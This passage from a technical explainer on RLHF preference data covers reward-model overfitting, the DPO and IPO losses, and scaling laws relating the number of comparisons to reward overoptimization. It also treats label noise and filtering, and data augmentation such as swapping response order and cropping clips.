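Each of the nine responses appears in eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled data trained the model on the same response up to eight times. The 36 pairs also contain less information than 36 separate yes-or-no choices, which could carry up to 36 bits. A ranking of nine responses carries at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits.

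The researchers solved the problem by processing all pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses, so each prompt contributed to only one update. This also reduced computation, because the model processed each response only once. The reward model stopped overfitting within the pass, and its held-out loss and accuracy improved considerably, even though the human judgements were the same.

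The analysis by Zhu and colleagues helps explain why stopping early works. If all options start with equal scores, one training step over the whole dataset gives each a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-option example, suppose option 1 beats option 2 in 730 of 1,000 comparisons but loses its only comparison with option 3. The scores are then proportional to 459 for option 1, −460 for option 2 and 1 for option 3. Option 1 still ranks first because option 3 can't get a large score from one comparison in a single step. Training a language model takes many steps per epoch, so the analysis can't be used to predict exactly when to stop.

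Other researchers haven't always seen such a sharp effect. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how response length affects RLHF, usually trained its reward models for one or two epochs, but held-out accuracy didn't fall significantly when training continued for five. This is compatible with the earlier findings, since a model can become badly overconfident without changing which response it ranks first. A rising held-out loss also doesn't always mean a worse model. Before training the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues trained a language model on answers written by people. Its held-out loss began rising after one epoch, but further training improved people's ratings of its answers, and they trained it for 16 epochs.

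InstructGPT's precautions were still common in 2025. Lambert reports that developers typically train for only one epoch and keep all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch to reduce overfitting. This is better evidence of what developers do than of how quickly today's larger reward models would overfit without these precautions.

### Unlimited margins in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so an infinite margin affects the language model directly. For each comparison, let h be the change in the log odds of the chosen response over the rejected one since the start of training:

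h = log(π(chosen) / π(rejected)) − log(π₀(chosen) / π₀(rejected))

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the frozen starting model. The DPO loss is −log sigmoid(τh), where τ is a positive constant. A larger τ is supposed to keep the model closer to its starting point.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that this control disappears when the labels all agree. The loss then keeps falling as h rises, so the optimal model gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of τ. This happens even when the labels agree only because the sample is small. If 80% of people prefer a response, three comparisons will all favour it 51% of the time. Unanimous labels are normal in DPO because most datasets have only one label per pair.

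Standard RLHF has some protection against overfitting because the reward model doesn't fit the labels perfectly. Developers stop its training early or penalize large weights, which keeps the scores finite, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model can limit how far the trained model moves. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. Stopping early helps with DPO too, but the DPO loss doesn't limit how far the model moves.

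Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability that people prefer the model's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the same terms, DPO maximizes the log odds of being preferred, which go to infinity as the probability approaches 1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always keeps some influence. The IPO loss for one comparison is

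(h − 1/(2τ))²

This loss is zero when h reaches 1/(2τ) and rises if h goes any further. To compare the two methods, suppose a model can give only two responses and starts with a 50% probability for each. The table shows the probability that a fully trained model would give to the response with more votes:

| τ | DPO, 80% of labels agree | DPO, all labels agree | IPO, 80% of labels agree | IPO, all labels agree |
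|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 100% | 65% | 73% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 57% | 62% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 54% | 56% |

Raising τ restrains DPO only when people disagree, but it restrains IPO even when they are unanimous. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, cites a simulation by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it. The simulation used a small set of options, so it supports the mathematics but doesn't establish that IPO trains better chatbots.

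According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), IPO uses the same target margin for every pair, whether easy or hard. The target is therefore too large for pairs in which one response is only slightly better, and too small for pairs with a large difference in quality. For example, a nearly even choice between two poems gets the same target as a choice between a correct proof and a wrong one.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that both methods also leave the probability of each individual response unconstrained. They control only the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose both responses start at 10%, and training reduces the chosen one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.37%. The odds in favour of the chosen response have risen from 1 to 2.7, which is IPO's target for τ = 0.5, so the loss is zero. But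 the model now gives the chosen response a tenth as often as before, and nearly 19 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that no annotator compared.

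## How much do additional comparisons help?

To measure how much extra comparisons help, researchers train many reward models, each on a dataset of a different size, and judge the responses that each model scores highest. They usually use a gold reward model to label the comparisons and judge the responses, which keeps costs down.

### Early results

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as chosen. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then used each proxy to improve a language model's responses, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

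The proxy and gold scores both rose at first, but with further optimization the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, which is overoptimization. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Few people would agree that it was better than "A sponge", so the gold model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the gold score's rise and fall is clear only in averages.

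To measure how far optimization had gone, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. This is the average, over the responses the optimized policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. For best-of-N it is about log N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 for N = 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the average gold score rose by

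best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α sets the initial rise and β the later decline. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Both coefficients in that formula changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy.

They didn't change as smoothly with the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely got below a loss of 0.693, the level of random guessing. To check whether the small datasets simply gave too few training steps, the researchers repeated the same data:

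| Training data | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Four passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing formula. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy, the attainable gain in gold score grows roughly as

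√min(log M, K)

They derive it from a simplified model. Every possible response has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The argument has four steps:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
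2. Any gain has to come from choosing a good response among those in the dataset. On average, at most 2pM of these suit the prompt.
3. The best of m independent draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average. Even someone who knew every gold score in the dataset could therefore gain no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).
4. The permitted divergence sets a separate limit. Choosing the best of N responses uses a divergence of roughly log N, so a budget of K allows a search through about e^K responses and a gain of at most σ√(2K).

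The smaller limit applies:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The logarithm comes from the third step. Exceptionally good responses are rare, so increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 raises the limit on the best response only from 3.0σ to 4.3σ.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this limit by picking about √(2M) responses and comparing each with every other. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 responses completely. Since the logarithm of √M is half that of M, the gain for large datasets is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. If the labels are noisy, ranking the responses by their share of wins still works, but it takes more comparisons to come equally close.

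The formula also gives a rule for how hard to optimize. K should be about log(pM), so doubling the dataset justifies about 0.69 more divergence. A smaller K doesn't make full use of the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Once K is the smaller limit, more comparisons don't raise the ceiling.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, generated 600 responses to each and split these into 300 pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained ten proxies per setting on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then chose among N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score it reached for any N.

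They repeated the test with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. They also replaced best-of-N with exponential tilting, which gives higher-scoring responses more probability and approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning. For each setting they fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) and calculated R², the share of the variation in the results that the curve accounts for:

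| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, log M fits slightly better, and statistical tests couldn't separate the two in any of the 0.6B settings. The tests did favour √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

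The near tie is unsurprising, because the √log M and log M curves have almost the same shape over this range. If both give the same gains at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ between those points by more than about 4% of the total rise. The gap grows larger only beyond the data, where going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add 59% of that rise under √log M and 74% under log M.

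### What a doubling buys

Under the square-root-logarithmic law, each doubling of the dataset adds a little less than the one before, but costs twice as much. The last column uses the earlier estimate of $24 per human comparison:

| Comparisons before and after | Rise in √(ln M) | Cost of the extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 1,200 | 0.134 | $14,400 |
| 6,000 to 12,000 | 0.115 | $144,000 |
| 60,000 to 120,000 | 0.103 | $1.4 million |
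| 300,000 to 600,000 | 0.096 | $7.2 million |

The last doubling adds 72% as much benefit as the first but takes 500 times as many extra comparisons, so each one adds about 1/700 as much. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons.

This rate is much worse than that of the √(d/n) bound in the previous section, where quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the error. The bound describes how accurately a reward model estimates the scores, while the law describes how good the best available response is. Even perfect estimates can't produce a response much better than any the policy is likely to write.

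Gao and colleagues suggest that timing could matter as well as quantity. If a developer collects fresh comparisons in k rounds and trains a new reward model each time, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of βd log k. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round, but didn't test this.

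### More labels or more prompts?

Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, only by adding prompts. Their smallest dataset had two prompts and their largest had 1,000, always with 300 comparisons per prompt. Because M was always 300 times the number of prompts, a + b log M would fit exactly as well with the number of prompts in place of M. The experiments therefore can't show how much a developer would gain from 300,000 more labels on the same 1,000 prompts.

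Proxies trained on more comparisons also trained for more steps. Each step used 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the fewest comparisons received one step and the proxy with the most received 500. Gao and colleagues made repeated passes over the same data, and their results suggest that additional steps alone contribute little, but their models were older and mostly smaller.

Adding prompts has some theoretical support. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) considers how to divide a fixed amount of compute between prompts and responses in the reinforcement learning stage. If every generated response takes the same compute, its error bound strongly favours more prompts over more responses per prompt. If processing a new prompt takes a lot of compute, the best number of responses per prompt rises with the two-thirds power of the ratio of compute per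 prompt to compute per response. An eightfold increase in that ratio justifies four times as many responses per prompt. This is only indirect evidence about preference datasets, because the responses have no human labels.

Another limitation is that the gold model's labels, like those in the test of iterative data smoothing, leave out much of what makes human judgements difficult. The assumption that scores are normally distributed also holds only approximately. For all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. They suggest testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

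### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used preferences that people had already expressed for free by voting on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each comparison, they paired two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as chosen, which produced about 15 million comparisons. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters in a single pass and measured held-out loss on 12 other test sets during training.

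The benefit of more comparisons depended on what the test measured:

- **Planted flaws.** When the rejected response contained a deliberate error or missed the point of the question, the loss fell steadily with more data for every size of model.
- **Checkable answers.** On programming, mathematics and knowledge questions, the 72B model improved throughout. The 7B model improved slightly on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the 1.5B model didn't improve on any.
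- **Matters of taste.** When the labels recorded the choices of people or of GPT-4, the loss soon stopped falling or even rose, whatever the size of the model.

A single curve for "quality" would hide these differences. They also complicate the square-root-logarithmic law, which assumes that the training labels and the final judgement come from the same source, whereas forum users and chatbot users may want different things.

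Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to length. Early in training, their model correctly ranked 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then barely changed, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Most of the data therefore went towards learning when shorter answers win. As the models relied less on length, they agreed less with judges who like long answers. When the 72B model was used to choose the best of 256 responses, its results on AlpacaEval, which tends to reward length, peaked after 600,000 training comparisons. Its results on Arena Hard, whose instructions ask for concise answers, improved until 10 million. But even after adjusting for style, the researchers found no benefit from more data on the tests of taste, so length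 can't be the whole explanation.

The votes were still useful as preparation. Wang and colleagues trained 72B reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, starting either from a plain language model or from the one trained on votes. These are the accuracies without and with the votes:

| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 70.5% → 78.8% | 75.0% → 79.5% | 82.3% → 82.4% |
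| Mathematics | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Chatbot users' choices | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |

With the votes, 7,000 comparisons gave better results on all three tests than 100,000 without them, though not better than 800,000. The votes helped less when the second dataset was larger. The datasets also come from different sources, so size doesn't explain all the differences between columns.

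Before choosing Stack Exchange, the researchers trained 7B models on 800,000 comparisons from each of three sites. On RM-Bench, the model trained on Stack Exchange scored 72.5%, against 60.9% for Quora and 60.7% for Reddit. A model trained only on comparisons from Stack Exchange's mathematics forum scored 75.0%, and came close to the full-site model on four other benchmarks. With the number of comparisons fixed, scores therefore depended heavily on the source but little on the range of topics.

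### When more data adds nothing

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) illustrate the importance of quality in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets, many with labels from language models, and checked them in two stages. In the first, people verified a small set under a strict protocol, and language models labelled more pairs using similar verified ones as examples. The search for new pairs focused on the reward model's mistakes. For each verified pair that the model ranked incorrectly, they looked for eight similar pairs, and for each one it ranked correctly with 90% confidence, they looked for one. In the second stage, they checked millions more pairs without further human work.

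In an experiment with an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the small starting dataset did not improve performance. With checked comparisons, performance kept rising as the dataset grew. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 of them, or 1.8% of the collection, had a higher average score on six benchmarks than the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

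This doesn't contradict the square-root-logarithmic law, because Aouad and colleagues took all their labels from one judge. Public datasets combine the standards of many judges, and some of their labels are simply wrong. Reversing such labels helped. Liu and colleagues' finished 8B model averaged 85.8 points on seven benchmarks after training on 26 million checked comparisons, and 88.6 when they also added discarded pairs with the labels swapped.

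The quality of the human work also mattered. Liu and colleagues compared three ways for people to check labels, starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0:

| What annotators had | Score after training |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also a full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

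Each method used a different subset of the data, and reward models trained on the unchecked subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 in the first row could therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 in the last row is probably too large to be. Spending money on more time per label may thus be better than spending it on more labels, even though it makes each label more expensive.

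### Which comparisons to keep

An earlier study tried to identify the harmful comparisons within a single dataset. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. They defined the preference strength of a pair as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over the ten models. It was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those pairs' labels. In one such pair, someone asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible advice.

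The researchers then sorted the pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each:

- The two weakest groups, with negative strength, produced models that did worse than random guessing on held-out comparisons.
- The next two, with strength near zero, produced models with an accuracy of about 50%.
- The other six taught the models something useful, but the strongest group wasn't the best when used alone.

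Reversing the labels in the two weakest groups improved the models trained on them. GPT-4's judgements on held-out pairs fit this pattern, matching the original label in 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. But GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases, so their agreement doesn't prove that the annotators were wrong.

Removing label errors can help more than adding data, as a rough calculation shows. If 20% of labels are reversed at random, the average evidence per label falls to 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 60% of its original value. Detecting a slight preference equally well then takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons (1/0.6²).

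Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested whether a smaller dataset could beat the full one. They trained a first reward model on about 120,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and kept the pairs with the largest difference between the two scores. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs, used it to train a policy, and had GPT-4 compare the policy's answers with the chosen responses in the test data. The table shows how often the policy won, with the share of comparisons kept in brackets:

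| Starting model | All comparisons | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Randomly removing a large part of the data did little damage, which is consistent with diminishing returns. The filtered subsets did better than the full dataset for all three models, and filtering also helped with DPO. The size of the benefit from filtering is less certain because the table reports the best of several subset sizes, and with 512 test prompts each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points.

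The result seems to conflict with the earlier point that close pairs carry the most information. A close pair is informative when its label is reliable, but HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, and for a close pair that label is nearly random. Filtering removes these pairs but may leave only easy ones. Lin and colleagues found that performance generally declined when they kept less than about half the data, and they suspect that the reward model then learned an oversimplified preference. Their filter also ignores which response won, so it would keep the pair about studying for a test, in which the rejected response scored much higher. Because the filter needs a reward model trained on the full dataset, the developer still has to pay for the comparisons it removes.

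## Why can examples with no new human label reduce overfitting?

Suppose an annotator prefers response A to response B, and a program then rewrites both as bulleted lists. The new pair gets the same label, although nobody has compared the lists. Copying the label adds no information about what people prefer, so it seems odd that training on both pairs could produce a better reward model than training on the original alone.

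The extra information comes from the developer's assumption that a change of format doesn't change the preference. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, describe augmentation as a way of "teaching invariance to the model". A model is invariant to a change if making that change to its input doesn't alter its output. *SURF* (2022) explicitly assumes that people may keep the same preference between video clips when a program slightly shifts or resizes them.

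### How an assumption rules out models

Imagine ten comparisons in which the chosen response happens to be a bulleted list and the rejected one is prose. A reward model could fit all ten by adding a bonus w to the score of every list. Now the developer adds a copy of each comparison with the formats exchanged, so that the chosen response is prose. The bonus is right for ten records and wrong for the other ten. If the model uses nothing else, its average loss is

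½ × [−log sigmoid(w) − log sigmoid(−w)]

This loss is smallest at w = 0, where it equals 0.69, the same as for a model that has learned nothing. At w = 3 it is 1.55. To get a low loss on all 20 records, the model has to find something in the content that separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) shows that in linear regression, training on every transformed copy gives the same result as using only the features that the transformation leaves unchanged. If the same held for a reward model with 4,096 features, half of them about formatting, augmentation would halve d in the √(d/n) bound, lowering the bound as much as doubling the number of human comparisons. This isn't guaranteed for a large network, because it can ignore formatting on the copies it has seen and still react to it on other inputs.

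### The variance argument

Chen, Dobriban and Lee explain the benefit as a reduction in variance, which measures how much an estimate changes from one sample to another. Suppose a reward model's loss on one comparison is 0.2 with lists and 0.6 with prose, and its losses on a second comparison are 0.8 and 1.2. The average of all four is 0.7. If a developer estimates this average from one record drawn at random, the variance is 0.13. If the developer instead draws one comparison at random and averages the losses for its two formats, the estimate is either 0.4 or 1.0, which is still correct on average but has a variance of 0.09.

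The general rule, for any quantity calculated from an example, is

total variance = variance between examples + average variance between versions of one example

Averaging over all versions of a comparison removes the variation that comes from which version the model happens to see. The remaining variation depends on which comparisons people happened to judge, so reducing it takes more human labels. Averaging also makes the training gradients depend less on accidents of format.

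The proof assumes that a transformed example, together with its label, is exactly as likely to occur as the original. This is stricter than requiring the label to stay correct. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 6 turned upside down. Its label is still correct, because somebody wrote it as a 6, but upside-down 6s are rare in real data and look like 9s, so training on them makes the two digits harder to tell apart.

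To test the condition, the researchers transform half of a dataset and train a classifier to predict whether an example was transformed. Accuracy near 50% means the transformed data resemble the originals. They found strongly preferred orientations in molecules and three-dimensional shapes. A developer could run the same test on paraphrased responses.

Augmentation can also remove a useful clue. If careful writers make fewer errors and format their answers neatly, a reward model can use messy formatting as a sign of errors it can't detect directly. Training on copies with random formatting teaches the model to ignore this clue. Lawrence and colleagues prove that such correlations can make augmentation harmful in regression with more features than examples, even when every label is correct. In RLHF, losing the clue may be worthwhile, since a policy could easily learn to format its answers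 neatly without making fewer errors.

Chen and colleagues find that when the condition holds only approximately, averaging still lowers the variance but introduces a bias. More data reduces the variance further but not the bias, so a transformation that helps with a small dataset may hurt with a large one.

In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) measured how many extra real images a model trained without augmentation would need to match the accuracy of one trained with it. With 50,000 images, a mixture of strong random distortions was worth about 100,000 more, but its benefit fell quickly as the dataset grew. Flipping images from left to right helped less at first, but the fitted curves show a benefit up to 350,000 images.

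### Swapping the order of the responses

The simplest way to transform a preference comparison is to swap the two responses and change the label to match, so "the first is better" becomes "the second is better". This assumes that the order of the responses doesn't affect which one is better. That assumption is about as safe as any in preference learning, but whether the swap helps depends on the model.

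The usual reward model scores each response separately. Its loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, not on which response came first. Swapping the order of the responses therefore gives a record with exactly the same loss and gradient as the original, so adding it only repeats the comparison.

Other models read both responses together and choose the better one, a distinction *GRAM* (2025) explains. Such a model can favour a response because of its position. Suppose it gives the first response a 70% chance of being better when response A comes first and a 60% chance when response B does, so it picks the first response both times. In log odds, these answers reflect a preference of 0.22 for A and 0.63 for the first position.

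If A is the chosen response, the judge's loss is 0.36 when A comes first and 0.92 when A comes second, an average of 0.64. Without its preference for the first position, the judge would give A a 56% chance in both orders, and the average loss would be 0.59. Training on both orders therefore pushes the position preference towards zero, while training only on the order with A first would strengthen it.

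Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 3,500 comparisons with labels from GPT-4. The table also shows what happened when they used more comparisons instead:

| Training data | Same verdict in both orders | Favours the first position | Agrees with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 comparisons | 73.5% | 19.8% | 75.9% |
| 3,500 with swapping | 78.9% | 15.3% | 76.5% |
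| 10,000 comparisons | 78.3% | 17.3% | 78.9% |

Swapping improved consistency slightly more than nearly tripling the data did, but it improved agreement only about a fifth as much. With roughly 5,000 test questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so swapping's gain in agreement could be due to chance. These results would fit with swapping teaching a judge to ignore position but little about which answers are good. *OffsetBias* (2024), however, reports that swapping raised accuracy on every benchmark but didn't significantly improve consistency between the two orders.

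Position bias persists. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four language models on 1,200 pairs each. When the models had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the setup. A judge covered by *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) scored 75.8 or 29.6 on the same instruction-following test, depending on the order of the responses. The paper's method randomizes the order during training, and its verdicts were much more stable. *MJ1* (2026) also rewards a judge during training for staying consistent when the responses swap places.

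### Copies are worth less than new comparisons

Eight versions of one comparison share most of their content and the same human choice, including any mistake in it. Survey researchers face a similar problem when they interview several members of one household. Their formula for the equivalent number of independent interviews can serve as an illustration here:

effective comparisons = Nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

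N is the number of human comparisons, k is the number of versions of each (including the original), and ρ is the correlation between the evidence from two versions. For 1,000 human comparisons, it gives:

| Correlation ρ | 2 versions | 8 versions | Unlimited versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 1,096 | 1,111 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 | 1,778 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,818 | 4,706 | 10,000 |

The total cannot exceed N/ρ. When ρ is 0.5 or more, eight versions provide most of the possible benefit, so a developer gains more from adding a different kind of transformation than from adding more versions of the same kind.

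In the earlier example of lists and prose, the losses in the two formats have a correlation of 0.38, so by the formula the two formats are equivalent to 2 / 1.38 = 1.44 separate comparisons. This matches the fall in variance from 0.13 to 0.09.

In real training, nobody knows ρ in advance, and it can differ between transformations and between parts of a model. In *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*, Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022) prove that augmentation can increase the uncertainty of an estimate, depending on the data, the method and the number of copies. But the image distortions that Geiping and colleagues tested tripled the effective size of a dataset, which under this formula would require a ρ of one third or less. A developer who treats copies as independent comparisons also risks the kind of early overfitting that InstructGPT's correlated pairs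 caused.

### The cost of wrong labels

A transformation sometimes reverses the true preference while the record keeps its old label. Suppose this happens at random to a share e of the labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that, with a version of DPO that corrects for random errors, the bound on the policy's error grows from √(d/n) to

1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

For the same bound, n noisy labels are therefore worth about n(1 − 2e)² clean ones, which extends the earlier calculation for 20% errors to other rates:

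| Share of wrong labels | Value of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 810 |
| 10% | 640 |
| 20% | 360 |
| 30% | 160 |
| 50% | 0 |

Adding noisy copies to clean data can reduce its total value if training gives them equal weight. With one copy per comparison, a rough calculation that combines both limits puts the value of each pair of records at

2(1 − e)² / (1 + (1 − 2e)ρ)

human comparisons. This falls below 1 when more than about 19% of the copies have wrong labels at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.9, the limit is about 5%. Copies that closely resemble the original have little to add, so a few errors are enough to cancel the benefit.

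Moderate random label errors seem to have little effect on a reward model's accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found little effect. But random errors do shrink the margins, even though they don't change which response the model should rank first. If 73% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are then reversed, A wins 64% of the time, and the fitted margin falls from 1 to 0.57.

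This loss isn't visible in accuracy, but it affects how well the reward model selects responses. Wu used the models trained with some labels reversed for best-of-N sampling with up to 64 responses, and measured the quality of the selected responses with the reward model trained on the original labels. The improvement in quality from sampling shrank as the share of reversed labels grew and disappeared at 50%, although every model's own scores kept rising with N.

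Augmentation errors are probably concentrated among close preferences, because a small change of wording can easily reverse a close preference but will rarely make a terrible answer better than a good one. This matters because Wu found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest margins nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact.

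Errors are also hardest to find in close pairs. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate the lowest possible error rate for a detector that has one label and knows the true margin. If reversed and correct labels are equally common, this rate is 1 / (1 + e^|margin|). The detector would be wrong 5% of the time at a margin of 3, 27% at a margin of 1, and half the time at 0.

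Systematic errors are worse because they all push in the same direction and don't average out. One program usually produces all the copies, so it is likely to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a paraphrasing program tends to make chosen responses more formal, and this moves the apparent preference for formal answers from 50% to 53%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses a shift of this size to illustrate how a reward model learns a bias in human labels. The fitted margin moves by log(0.53 / 0.47), or 0.12. Its standard error is 0.20 with 100 independent comparisons, which could hide the bias, but only 0.02 with 10,000, so the reward model reliably learns the false preference.

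Labels with fewer errors can still give a worse estimate if those errors are systematic. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a medical trial in which the true effect of a drug is 1.0. Labels with random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other sets of labels were more accurate overall, but their errors fell mainly on one group of patients, and they gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

### Designing a fair test

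The test set should contain human labels on unaltered responses. If it includes augmented copies, their labels depend on the assumption being tested, and a model that has learned a false assumption will score well.

The developer also has to divide the data before augmenting it. Otherwise, one version of a comparison can end up in the training set and another in the test set, where the model only has to recognize it. In *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, one classifier scored 0.960 out of 1 when the researchers split social media posts into chunks and duplicated examples from rare classes before dividing the data. It scored 0.670 when they divided the data first. A simpler classifier fell only from 0.686 to 0.658, so the leak greatly exaggerated the difference between the two classifiers.

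Preference data should be split into training and held-out sets by prompt, so that all comparisons from one prompt, along with their augmented copies, are in the same set. Comparisons often share a prompt or even a response, so splitting them at random would leak information between the sets even without augmentation.

If each comparison has eight versions, one pass through the augmented data takes eight times as many steps as one pass through the originals. Any improvement could come from the extra steps, so one baseline should train on the originals for the same number of steps. But eight passes over a small dataset may cause overfitting, which would make augmentation look better than it is. A second baseline should stop training when its loss is lowest on a separate validation set of human labels. If augmentation beats both baselines, neither longer training nor stopping the baseline at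 the wrong time can explain the gain.

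## How can one labelled comparison be turned into several?

A person who prefers a clip of a robot walking steadily to one of it stumbling would probably make the same choice if both clips started half a second later. *SURF* relies on this to get more training pairs from each judgement by trimming the clips. In 2022, its researchers believed theirs was the first augmentation method designed for reward learning. Text can't be trimmed as safely, so developers ask annotators to rank several responses at once, or use a program to reword them.

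### Cropping clips

SURF's way of trimming clips, called temporal cropping, works as follows:

1. Take two clips of 60 time steps each, with a label for the better one.
2. Pick a random length from 45 to 55 steps.
3. Cut a piece of that length from each clip, with a separate random starting point for each.
4. Train the reward model on the two pieces with the original label.

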